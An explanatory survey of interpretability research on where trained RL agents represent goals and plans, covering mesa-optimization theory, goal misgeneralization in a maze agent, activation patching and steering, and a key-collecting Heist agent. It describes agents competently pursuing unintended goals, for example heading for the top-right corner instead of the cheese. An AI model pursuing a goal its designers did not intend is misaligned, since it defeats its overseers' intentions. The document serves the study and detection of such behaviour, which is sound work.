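# Where trained agents keep their goals and plans, and whether learned search is a separable part

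## Does learned search sit in a separate part of the network?

In learned search, a neural network produces several possible courses of action, evaluates them and selects one, using a procedure it acquired during training. Conventional chess programs also search, but a person wrote their search as explicit code, so anyone with the code can read it, switch it off or give it a different goal. In a trained network, the corresponding procedure, if it exists, lies somewhere among millions of learned numbers. Since 2023, several research groups have examined the internals of networks that play simple games and found that information about a goal's location, or about the agent's later moves, is concentrated in a few identifiable places. Whether any of them has found a search procedure that occupies its own part of the network, where a person could inspect or edit it, depends on what exactly they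 located.

### The networks and their parts

A neural network takes in numbers that describe a situation, multiplies and adds them in a series of stages called layers, and produces numbers that represent an answer. One run from input to answer is called a forward pass. The multipliers, called weights, stay fixed after training, while the intermediate results, called activations, change with the input. Training means running the network on many examples, scoring its answers, and adjusting the weights slightly to improve the score. In reinforcement learning, the score comes from rewards the network earns by acting, for example by winning a game.

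A policy network outputs a choice of action. Given a chess position, it might return 60% for a knight move, 25% for a rook move and small percentages for everything else. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the policy network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines this network with a hand-written tree search, but they left the search out so that any looking ahead had to happen within a single forward pass. In AXRP's *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), a podcast interview, Jenner said that people and hand-written programs have to consider future moves to play this well, so the network either is extremely good at rules of thumb or does something similar to looking ahead.

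Many game-playing networks are convolutional, which means that they apply the same small patterns of weights at every location in an image. Each pattern produces a grid of activations, called a channel, that is laid out like the image. If the image shows a maze, one channel might have high activations only at the goal, and another only along the walls. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that has 128 channels at a point about halfway through. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid, which makes 32,768 activations in total.

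The Leela network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and it keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares of the board. Attention heads move information between these lists. For each pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information passes from one square to the other. Some of Leela's heads move information mainly between squares that are one move apart for a particular chess piece. For example, a "knight head" moves information to f3 mainly from e5, g5, d4 and the other squares a knight's move away.

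### Optimizers that training produces

Interest in finding search inside such networks owes much to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that the system itself explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer by this definition because it searches through possible weights, and they call it the base optimizer. If the trained network also runs an optimization process, toward an objective of its own, it is a mesa-optimizer (they give *mesa* as Greek for "below", the opposite of *meta*).

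A system's behaviour does not show whether it is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without running any search, because its designer did the searching. The difference matters to Hubinger and colleagues because an optimizer can competently pursue the wrong goal. They imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training, so the agent's behaviour there cannot show which goal it learned. If it is then placed among blue doors and red furniture, it may navigate skilfully to the furniture. People could better anticipate such behaviour if they could tell whether a network performs optimization, what it optimizes for and what information it takes into account. Hubinger added in an interview with AXRP (2021) that it is hard to estimate how often training will produce optimizers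 without a description of their internal structure.

Hubinger and colleagues also argued that games are a likely place for search to emerge. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of policies still in the running. It can spend f(x) of that budget on building a network able to do x bits of search for itself when it runs, and it must spread whatever remains over all N situations. Each situation then receives

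(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. The first term shrinks as N grows and the second does not. One more bit of run-time search is therefore worth having whenever it costs fewer than N bits of training, and a game like chess, with its huge variety of positions, has a very large N. They present this as a toy model. They also point to a consideration on the other side: developers spend vastly more computation on training a model than on running it, which favours a network of finely tuned heuristics, with most of the optimization already done.

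Hubinger and colleagues apply the term "mesa-optimizer" to a whole network when it implements an optimization process, and they warn against using it for a subsystem or subagent inside the network. A network could therefore meet the definition with its search spread across every layer, leaving no separate part for a researcher to edit.

The definition's proposers also conceded that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" existed, which would make it hard to say whether a given model is one. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* describes a middle case, which its writers consider likely in current networks, where heuristics approximate parts of optimization without being clean search. *searching for searching for search*, an essay written mostly in 2022, says researchers in this area hope to find the search process and then work out which goal drives it, and calls the project "conceptually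 fraught". Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) are more confident. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they say that an agent trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban is a mesa-optimizer and that they can locate its planning process.

### A goal, a plan, look-ahead and search

Some of this disagreement comes from using one word for several things. A maze of nine squares is enough to separate them.

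| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | open | open | cheese |
| 2 | open | wall | wall |
| 1 | agent | open | open |

Redirecting an agent by editing a stored goal is not evidence of search. Suppose that one channel of a network holds a high number at C3, and that the later layers apply a fixed rule: step sideways toward the high number if that square is open, and otherwise step up or down toward it. On a grid without walls, the rule always reaches the cheese. In this maze, it takes the agent right to B1 and then C1, where it gets stuck beneath a wall. The network has a goal representation, meaning activations that encode what or where the agent is trying to reach. If an experimenter moved the high number from C3 to A3, the agent would walk up the left-hand side to A3, even though the network computes only the next step and never compares routes.

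A plan representation encodes actions that the agent will take after its next step. In the maze, it could consist of marks for "up" on A1 and A2 and for "right" on A3 and B3. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also treat a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. The network can produce such marks from memory if this arrangement of walls appeared so often in training that the network maps it directly to the route. The marks can also have no effect on what the agent does, if another pathway chooses its steps.

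Look-ahead is computing the current move from representations of later moves. Here the agent goes up at A1 because the network has already represented the moves from A3 to B3 and on to the cheese, and erasing those representations changes the first step. Look-ahead requires only one line of moves, but a network that searches would generate both the route that starts to the right and the route that starts upward, determine that the first ends at C1 and the second at the cheese, and select the second. Jenner and colleagues make the same distinction when describing their work on chess, which concerns look-ahead along a single line and does not test whether the network compares lines. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, defines search as considering many plans and picking the best one by some criterion.

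Some planning falls between look-ahead and search. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. An agent that drafts one route, detects that it runs into a wall and repairs the faulty stretch would meet all three conditions without holding two complete routes at once. Its successive drafts could be called candidates, but search also requires selecting among candidates. If each repair overwrites the previous draft and nothing ranks the new one against the old, "plan revision" is a more exact description than "search".

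From outside, the rote plan, the look-ahead and the full search all look alike, since each takes the agent up, up, right and right.

### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers can study a network's activations by recording them or by interfering with them, and probing uses recordings. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity from a network's activations, while the network itself stays unchanged. To look for planned moves, a researcher runs the agent through thousands of levels, saves the activations at each square along with the move the agent later made there, and trains the probe to predict the move from the activations. Bush and colleagues use linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and choose the answer with the highest sum. They deliberately keep the probes simple because a more powerful classifier might work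 out the route from the position of the walls, and its success would then reflect its own ability rather than the agent's.

Even a simple probe needs a baseline, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several. One can train the same probe on a network with random weights, which often yields a surprisingly good score, or on shuffled labels, which the probe can only memorize. Bush and colleagues compare their probes with ones trained only on the raw board. Even with these controls, a probe can show only that information is present, not that the network uses it. Belinkov cites experiments by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which probes could recover a property from networks whose training task did not require it.

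To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and observe the output. Ablation does this by setting chosen activations or weights to zero, or to a neutral value such as their average, to see what the network can no longer do. It is a blunt method because an activation usually carries several kinds of information, and ablation removes them all together. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add that zero is not a special value for a network, and that ablation tends to take the network further from its training conditions than patching does.

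Activation patching, also called resampling, replaces chosen activations with those from another input. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, describes it as three forward passes on two inputs. In a maze version, the first pass runs the network with the cheese in the top-left corner, and the second keeps the same walls but puts the cheese in the bottom-right. The third repeats the first, but with one channel's activations replaced by those from the second. If the agent then sets off for the bottom-right, that channel carries the position of the cheese in a form that the rest of the network acts on. Because both mazes have the same walls, the swap cannot have affected anything that depends on the walls alone.

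The direction of the replacement matters. In what Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, the researcher copies activations from an altered input into a normal run to see what breaks, which tests whether the activations are *necessary*. In denoising, the researcher copies activations from the normal input into the altered run to see what restores the behaviour, which tests whether they are *sufficient*. Suppose that a third component responds only when components A and B both supply the right signal. Restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still wrong, so denoising misses them both, while noising finds each one. If either A or B is enough, noising A has no effect because B still supplies the signal, but denoising finds them both. The first case shows why it is unsafe to conclude, as *PatchLens* does, that the relevant information lay elsewhere if a patch leaves the output unchanged.

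Networks do contain such substitutes. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which contribute little until a researcher disables the head that normally performs their function. In one set of experiments they cite, the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head looked less than a third as important as it was. Patching also detects only what differs between the two inputs, and its results hold only for the range of inputs the researcher tried.

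### Five tests for a separable component

Localizing a function means showing that it depends mainly on a small, named set of components. Separability is a stricter requirement. A separable component does one job, accounts for most of that job, and is something a person can read or change without disturbing the rest of the network. Four of the tests below cover the parts of this definition, and the fifth checks whether the job is search.

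*Concentration* is how few of the network's components carry out the function. The count means little without the unit, because "one component" can be a whole layer or a single attention weight. It is also at best an upper bound on the number needed. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that researchers who identify a set of responsible components usually don't claim to have found the smallest such set.

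A small set of parts may still explain little of the behaviour. *Completeness* is how much of the behaviour the located parts account for. One way to measure it is to overwrite everything outside the set and see whether the behaviour survives. Another is to compare the effect of editing the network with the effect of changing the environment. Suppose that moving the stored position of the cheese sends an agent to the new spot in half of all mazes, while moving the actual cheese sends it there in nine out of ten. Some other part of the network must then also be tracking the cheese.

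To test *specificity*, whether the parts also do other jobs, a researcher can make a change that should have no effect if they don't. For example, the researcher can patch the supposed cheese channels with activations from a maze that has different walls but the cheese in the same place. If the agent's route changes, either those channels carry something besides the cheese's location or the patch has disrupted the network in some other way.

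*Separability* in the narrow sense means that a person can change the part alone and leave the agent's other abilities intact. For example, an agent redirected to a new square should still find its way around the walls to get there. Specific components can fail this test. If two channels always agreed during training, later layers may depend on that agreement, and editing only one channel creates a combination that never occurred in training.

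The test for *search* is whether the network compares alternatives. This requires evidence of at least two candidate lines, a quantity that ranks them, and a choice that follows the ranking. A probe that reads out two routes provides evidence only of the candidates. Stronger evidence would come from raising the value attached to the losing route and seeing the agent take it, or from cutting the connections through which one route suppresses the other and finding that both remain active. The fixed rule in the nine-square maze, which has a single channel for the cheese, could do well on all four of the other tests but would fail this one.

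## The maze agent and its eleven cheese-tracking channels

Mini and colleagues studied where a trained network keeps its goal, using a network that moves a mouse through a maze to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues had already trained it by reinforcement learning on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, ranging from 3×3 to 25×25 squares. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and earns a reward of +10 when it reaches the cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At each step it takes in a 64×64 pixel colour image of the whole maze and returns probabilities for moving in each of the four directions or staying put. It keeps no memory between steps, so after every move it has to redo any computation about the route.

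### A skilled mouse with the wrong destination

During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes passes the turning and continues toward the top-right corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The agent that Hubinger and colleagues imagined, which learned to seek red things instead of doors, would be another example. A mouse that got lost in unfamiliar mazes would have a different problem, because it would have lost the skill as well.

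The usual explanation, as with the red doors, is that two goals earned the same reward in training. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks, each with a different size of cheese region, and this explanation fits the network whose cheese was always in the single top-right square. Going to the cheese and going to the corner earned that mouse the same reward. The explanation fits less well for the network that Mini and colleagues mainly studied, which was trained with a 5×5 region. A comment under their forum post points out that a mouse that went to this region would still have to find the cheese inside it. Going to the corner was therefore never enough to earn the full reward, yet the trained mouse often heads for the corner and leaves the cheese behind.

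The comment presents this as support for shard theory, the hypothesis that guided the project. According to shard theory, reinforcement learning gives an agent several goals, each of which gains influence in situations like those where it led to reward. Even two goals don't explain everything this mouse does. In some mazes it settles well short of the top-right corner without going to the cheese, and the team admitted that it had at first dismissed these cases as exceptions.

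### Predicting which way the mouse will turn

If the mouse's choice depends on the situation, features of the maze should predict it. Mini and colleagues tested this using "decision squares", where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner split. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes, discarded those that had no decision square or had the cheese in the region where it was placed during training, and kept 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, was right 82.4% of the time using only three distances. It made over a third fewer wrong guesses than always guessing "cheese".

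The mouse is less likely to reach the cheese as any of three distances grows: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The distance to the corner matters most, since prediction accuracy falls to 75.9% without it and only to about 82% without either of the others. In one maze the mouse makes a four-square detour for the cheese, but in another, where the cheese is farther from the corner, it won't make even a two-square detour.

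The third distance, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, is the most interesting for a theory of what the mouse computes, but it has the weakest support. An agent that wanted its reward soon would respond to the number of steps to the cheese, not to the straight-line distance through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it. But the step count and the straight-line distance from the decision square rise and fall together in most mazes, so their effects are hard to separate. The team also reported in the forum discussion that the straight-line distance did not predict the choice in some regressions on a second set of 10,000 runs. In the networks with other training regions, from 3×3 up to 15×15, the number of steps and the distance to the corner always had the expected sign. The straight-line distance from the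 decision square had no effect in three of the thirteen networks and the opposite sign in one.

### Eleven channels picked by eye

The search for the goal inside the network began with channel 55, one of 128 in a layer about halfway through. Peli Grietzer, one of the team, noticed that its activations were positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse's attraction to the cheese weakened slightly but reliably, and he saw no other effect. He and Alexander Turner then went through the other channels by eye and found eleven in all whose pattern moved when the cheese moved: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

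Choosing channels by eye finds only those with a pattern that a person can recognize. A channel that mixed the cheese's position with the layout of the walls might look like noise, and so might channels that carried the position only in combination. Eleven channels have an obvious cheese signal, but others may also track the cheese.

To test whether these channels influence the mouse through the cheese's position, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in all eleven at once with those from a donor maze. If the channels carry only that position, a donor maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched.

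The gap between the 40% and 11% figures is good evidence that the channels carry the cheese's position in a form that later layers use. The 11% shows that they also carry something else that weakly affects the mouse. It is harder to tell from the 40% how much of the mouse's cheese-seeking depends on these channels, because even completely replacing the cheese signal would often leave the first move unchanged. Both cheese locations may lie down the same branch, or the mouse may be heading for the corner in either case. The 40% needs to be compared with how often the most probable action changes when the cheese itself moves, and that figure is missing.

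A second version of the test gives a less clear result. In 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues measured the average change in action probabilities over all free squares, and compared it with the change for eleven other channels chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Donor maze with cheese in the same place | Donor maze with cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
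| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the location of the cheese in the donor maze matters for the cheese-tracking channels and hardly at all for the random ones. But when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, replacing the cheese-tracking channels should not disturb the mouse, and it still does so more than replacing random ones. The disturbance is 70% as large as with a random cheese location. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of location is weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate.

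They suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour, so replacing their values in any way would have a larger effect. In a spot check, a random replacement of channel 55 changed the action probabilities by 0.31%, against 0.06% for channel 52, which they had drawn at random. They also point out that the average could reflect either many tiny changes or a few large ones at important squares. Both explanations are reasonable, but the first doesn't show that the channels carry information only about the cheese. If they carry other information too, overwriting them will also disturb that.

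### Changing one activation out of 32,768

If later layers use channel 55 to locate the cheese, editing the channel should give them a false location. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in the channel to +5.5, at the grid position for their chosen target, and then ran the rest of the network. In many mazes the mouse walked to the target and ignored the real cheese. The researchers had tuned the size of the edit by hand on one maze.

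The edit works best when the target is toward the upper right. For the largest mazes, a team member guessed that editing about eleven activations would succeed roughly 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom right, but stressed that nobody had measured these rates. The published measurements show the same pattern, with the mouse becoming harder to steer to a target the farther it lies from the path between the start and the top-right corner.

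For those measurements, Mini and colleagues defined a score called normalized path probability. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gives to each correct move along the shortest path to a square. For a path of n moves with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

Suppose a target is four moves away and the network gives the correct moves probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. Their product, 0.324, is the chance that the mouse gets there without a wrong move. The score is the fourth root of that product, about 0.75. Taking the root makes the scores of near and distant squares comparable. If every correct move has probability 0.9, the path scores 0.9 at any length, even though the chance of walking it without error is 35% for ten moves and about 1.5% for forty.

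The score can also hide a decisive mistake. If the mouse is 99% likely to make each of nine correct moves and 1% likely to make the tenth, it goes straight to the target less than once in a hundred attempts, but the score is still about 0.63.

With the cheese removed, the channel 55 edit gave an average score of 0.647 over all the squares the mouse could reach in 13×13 mazes. When Mini and colleagues instead raised one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0, the average rose to 0.695. These scores reflect the probability of each correct move, not the probability of reaching the target. On a ten-move path where every correct move had the average probability, the mouse would go straight to the target 1.3% of the time with the first edit and 2.6% with the second, though it could also arrive after some wandering. Raising channel 55 further on its own doesn't match the eleven-channel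 result, so the gain doesn't come only from a stronger edit.

Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they hadn't found. That is probably right, but some of the difference may come from how crude the edits are. Real cheese produces a pattern of different shape and strength in each channel, while the eleven-channel edit puts the same number at one point in every channel. Copying in the natural activations of all eleven channels from a maze with cheese on the target square would show how much of the shortfall comes from imitating those patterns poorly and how much from mechanisms outside the eleven channels.

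### Adding and subtracting the cheese

Before they found any of the individual channels, the team influenced the mouse by changing the whole layer at once. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They called the result the cheese vector, which has one number for each of the layer's 32,768 activations. In a toy network with two activations, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without would give a cheese vector of (1, 1). The team computed the vector with the mouse at the start, then subtracted it from the layer's activations at every step.

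In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect. If the vector controlled how strongly the mouse pursued cheese, adding it should have made that turn more likely, so the team looked for another explanation. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector keeps the network from detecting the cheese at one location, while adding it only signals cheese where the network has already detected it.

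As his explanation predicts, the team found that a cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is in about the same place, within about two squares. In several mazes the mouse behaves almost exactly as if someone had removed the cheese, but in a few it does not, so "hiding the cheese" is only an approximation. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the effect isn't due to disruption in general.

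A reader of the forum post by Mini and colleagues proposed trying the subtraction at different layers. Subtracting the cheese from the input image would remove it, and subtracting it from later layers should keep working as long as the network is mainly decoding the image. The layer where the subtraction stops working would then be where the mouse has begun to plan its moves. This test could help locate where the network computes a route, although a failure at some layer might only mean that the network had put the cheese's position into a form that depends on where the mouse is.

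The team built a second vector for the top-right corner. They altered a maze so that a path reached the extreme top right, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Here the asymmetry is reversed, since adding the vector makes the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it does not make it less likely. Mini and colleagues think the vector may raise the priority of going to the corner, but this does not explain why subtraction fails. Because the two mazes differ in layout, the vector could also convey the false information that a path to the corner exists. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector can make the mouse ignore the cheese and head for the corner.

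### Why "distributed" claims less than "modular"

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". This is a weaker claim than calling them modular, which would mean they are separable components. Redundancy means that several channels carry the same information, so removing the goal would require finding every copy. It also explains why the loss of channel 55 had only a slight effect. The stronger pull of real cheese suggests that there are copies outside the eleven channels, and the patching results show that the eleven have some influence unrelated to the cheese's position.

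"Retargetable" means only that an edit can change where the mouse goes. The fixed rule in the nine-square maze is retargetable too, although it does no planning. The results do offer some support for separability in the narrow sense that one part can be changed while the rest keeps working. When Mini and colleagues edited channel 55 alone, the other ten channels still tracked the real cheese. They point out that this conflict could have seriously damaged the mouse's navigation, for example if the network used the cheese's position to locate the top-right corner. In many mazes the mouse still found its way around the walls to the false target.

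However, editing different channels can have different effects. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 seems to matter only in certain parts of the maze, and the team could not reliably steer the mouse with it. Any of the channels can be used to read the mouse's goal, since each shows where the cheese is. Predicting what an edit would do also requires knowing how the later layers use each channel, which the team said it did not yet deeply understand.

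### The position of a goal and the route to it

None of these experiments identifies the computation that turns the cheese's position into a route. The network probably hasn't finished that computation by the layer with the cheese-tracking channels. A convolutional layer passes information only between nearby locations, and no layer in this network connects distant ones until the very end. At the cheese-tracking layer, which is halfway through, the activations at the mouse's position therefore cannot yet depend on cheese at the far side of a large maze, so later layers must do at least some of the work of choosing a move toward it.

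Before the team published its results, project supervisor Alexander Turner (forum name TurnTrout) invited readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to guess how the network worked. One reader imagined that the network divides the maze into patches, records which points on the edge of each patch connect to one another, and merges the patches into larger ones. Another expected signals to spread outward from the cheese and the mouse until they met. A third proposed a much simpler network, in which some filters push the mouse up and to the right and others discourage moves into walls. All three networks could contain a channel that marks the cheese, and editing that channel could redirect the mouse.

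The mazes contain no loops, so only one direct route leads from the mouse to any given square, and the network has little need to compare routes. At a decision square, the mouse must choose between the cheese and the corner. The network could make that choice without representing either path in full, if the cheese and the corner each added to the probability of certain moves and it picked the move with the larger total. Nobody looked here for representations of both paths or for a value that ranks them, so whether the network searches remains untested. TurnTrout asked readers for the probability that the network has a "single mesa objective" over which it "plans", and four answered 0.5%, 10%, 10% and 80%. The mouse's choice depends on context, which is evidence against a single objective but leaves open whether the network plans.

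### A belief about the cheese or a motivation to seek it

A reader of the forum post by Mini and colleagues asked why they described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation", when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese changes the channel's activity, as one would expect if the channel encoded the mouse's information about the world.

One of the team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse toward some region of the maze, which follows the cheese if there is any. Under this definition, changing the mouse's representation of where the cheese is does change its motivation. The reply added that any motivation must eventually break down into operations that are not themselves motivations, so one can always look at one of these operations and ask where the motivation really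 is. Another reply argued more specifically that channels such as 42 and 88 seem to start separate computations, each of which encourages the mouse to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. The channels would then gate several forms of cheese-seeking rather than merely carry copies of the same information.

The first reply depends on a broad definition of motivation. By the same definition, a thermostat's thermometer is part of its drive to heat the room, since a false reading can turn the heating on, even though the set temperature hasn't changed. The cheese vector also favours the reader's interpretation, because its effect is tied to one location and closely resembles hiding the cheese. The mouse sometimes ignores an edited target, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, which fits that interpretation too. The difference between channels 42 and 88 is the best evidence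 for the team's view, but it comes from watching the mouse in individual mazes, not from systematic measurement. Because the mouse has only one kind of object to seek, a changed belief and a changed motivation produce nearly the same behaviour. An agent with several targets would offer a better chance to tell them apart.

The reader accepted that editing a belief can redirect this mouse, but doubted that such edits would reliably control a more capable agent. An agent that makes complicated plans may respond to a false belief in many ways, so no belief edit would dependably make it follow an instruction like "put the red balls in the blue basket". That would require finding and changing the agent's values. The team member agreed, and said that retargeting an advanced system's search was probably not a very practical way to control it. The project's main aim was to learn how training produces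 motivations.

The same distinction affects how to read the forecasts about separability. TurnTrout asked readers how likely it was that the influences on the network's policy would prove "roughly disjoint from the rest of agent capabilities". For example, it might be possible to edit or train what the agent is trying to do, such as going to a particular location, without affecting its general maze-solving abilities. Five readers from outside the team gave probabilities of about 12%, 25%, 30%, 60% and 80%. They answered after the team had finished its first round of experiments but before it published them, and the reader who answered 25% had already talked with the team about its results. TurnTrout said the team's own answers would follow in a later post.

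The reader who gave 12% required the edit to do something "more nontrivial than editing where it perceives the cheese". If channel 55 encodes a belief, that requirement excludes the team's most striking result. Even without the requirement, the published scores aren't enough to settle the forecast, because a low normalized path probability may mean either that the mouse ignored the new target or that it tried to get there and got lost. A better test would use only the runs in which the edited mouse heads for the false target, and compare its number of wrong turns with that of an unedited mouse heading for real cheese in the same square.

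## The key-collecting agent and its shared channels

The mouse sought only one kind of object, so nobody could tell whether its cheese-tracking channels were specific to cheese or would have tracked any target. Jonathan Shock supervised a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town on an agent with several targets. The thesis is probably by Ben Sturgeon, whose profile on the funding platform Manifund describes a degree under Shock on the inner workings of reinforcement-learning models.

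The agent plays Heist, a maze game from the same Procgen collection as the mouse's mazes. It has to reach a gem behind up to three coloured locks, each opened only by the key of its colour. The locks form layers, as *EnvGen* (2024) explains, so the agent must open the blue lock before the green one. In a level with all three locks, it therefore has to collect the blue, green and red keys in that order, and then the gem.

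The thesis used a small network with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. It trained the network with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method that keeps each change to the policy small. Training ran for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of generated levels. A network this small did not learn the game from the usual few hundred levels. The trained agent earned an average reward of 9.99 out of a maximum of 10.

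### Collecting keys that open nothing

The thesis set out to study how the agent chooses between targets. In a maze with no locks, the agent goes to the blue key first about 93% of the time, even though it could walk straight to the gem. According to *EnvGen*, Heist gives points only for the gem, so the detour earns nothing. The agent still follows an order that was necessary during training, much as the mouse kept heading for the top-right corner.

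This makes Heist a poor place to look for search. An agent that follows a fixed list only has to work out which item comes next, so it never needs to represent two routes or rank them. An agent that compared routes to the gem would skip useless keys.

### The same channels at different levels

To see how the network represents its target, the thesis author put the agent at the base of a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. At each step of a single run, the author recorded the network's activations four times, once each with a blue key, a green key, a red key and a gem in that place, and kept the agent's position and the walls the same. Keeping the walls the same matters because wall and background colours vary between Heist levels (*Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, 2023), and a change of colour could shift the activations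 by itself.

The thesis then averaged each channel over all its grid positions and followed the average through the run. The same channels responded to all four objects, at a different level for each, rather than one channel responding to blue keys and another to gems. Suppose a channel averages −9, −8 and −6 over three steps with the blue key in place, and −4, −3 and −1 with the green key. The second series is always five units higher, so the correlation between them is exactly 1 even though their levels differ. In the real network, the mean correlation between the runs for different objects was 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in the next layer, conv4a.

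These correlations are weaker evidence for shared channels than they seem. The four images differ in only one object, so a channel that ignored that object would have a correlation of 1. Even a channel that responded only to blue keys could have a high correlation, because everything else in the image would change its average in the same way each time. The gap between the lines is better evidence, and the thesis shows it for the channels where the objects differ most.

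The meaning of a channel's level is also uncertain. In normal play, the green key becomes the next target only after the agent has taken the blue one. The channel's level could therefore encode which object to pursue or how much of the game remains.

### Adding one number to a whole layer

If later layers use the level of activity to select the agent's target, changing that level should change the target. The thesis tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each of the four arms, by adding the same number to every activation in every channel of a layer. With no change to conv4a, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. It went to the green key 94% of the time with 4.8 added, and to the red key 52% of the time with 5.8 subtracted. At the extremes, it more often collected nothing, but it still usually reached a target.

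None of the other steering methods tested in the thesis gave such precise control, including activation vectors like those Mini and colleagues had used on the mouse. But the percentages are the peaks of a sweep over many offsets, so they show how far an edit can move the agent, not that the result was predictable. In an earlier layer, conv2a, steering to the red key worked best with a *positive* offset (75% at +0.30), and at +0.40 the agent went to the gem 12.2% of the time. Steering to the gem worked best in the earliest layer, conv1a, where it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 3% in conv4a. The thesis acknowledges that it is hard to know in advance which offset will lead to which object.

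This experiment is weak evidence about where the network keeps its goal, because it changes everything in the layer at once. It does show that the choice of target can change while the agent can still walk to a target. But choosing an arm is most of the task in a cross-shaped maze, so an agent that had lost much of its route-finding skill might still do well there.

### Marks on the places still to visit

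The channels' activations over whole games suggest why an offset might work. The average activation in several channels jumps whenever the agent collects something. In channel 18 of conv4a, the average starts at −12.6 and ends at −0.8. A map of this channel shows strongly negative activations along the corridors the agent has yet to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that object quickly rise to near zero. The thesis calls this *spatial gating*.

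On this account, adding a positive number to the whole layer makes an early stage of the game resemble a later one, so the agent goes for a later target. That fits the switch from blue to green but fits the other results less well, because larger positive offsets should then lead the agent to the red key and finally to the gem. In conv4a, negative offsets lead it to the red key instead, and offsets have little effect on whether it goes for the gem. The thesis suggests that the signal may somehow wrap around, but it does not claim to explain the red-key result.

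In a more direct test, the author set the activations to zero in chosen regions, which the thesis calls clamping. The author clamped three arms of the cross-shaped maze and left the fourth alone. The agent could still walk anywhere in the maze, but in 100% of the tests it went to the unclamped arm. It still avoided the clamped regions when the author shuffled the objects among the arms, so the edit acts on a place rather than on a particular kind of key.

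The thesis describes the negative values in two ways, as marking regions of interest and as suppressing future objectives. The clamping result also supports the first description, that strongly negative values mark places worth going. If they suppressed an objective, removing them should make the agent more likely to enter the region, but it becomes less likely to.

A simpler possibility, though, is that setting a region to zero erases whatever the network has recorded about it, including the key and perhaps the corridor. The agent would then avoid the arm because its later layers receive no information that anything is there. The cheese vector raised the same problem, since it had much the same effect as hiding the cheese. One could compare clamping with a patch from an otherwise identical maze in which that arm is empty. If the two edits had the same effect on later layers, "the agent no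 longer sees the key" would be as good a description as "the agent no longer wants to go there".

Clamping requires only some of the layer's 32 channels. The author removed channels from the edit one at a time and kept only those whose removal made clamping less reliable. The remaining 13 were enough to keep the agent out of any clamped region in every test, and leaving out just one of them could reduce the success rate by up to 25%. Although all 13 are needed in this set, removing channels in a different order might lead to a different or smaller one. The 13 channels make up about 41% of the layer, so the function is much less concentrated than in the maze network, where 11 of 128 channels had a visible cheese signal.

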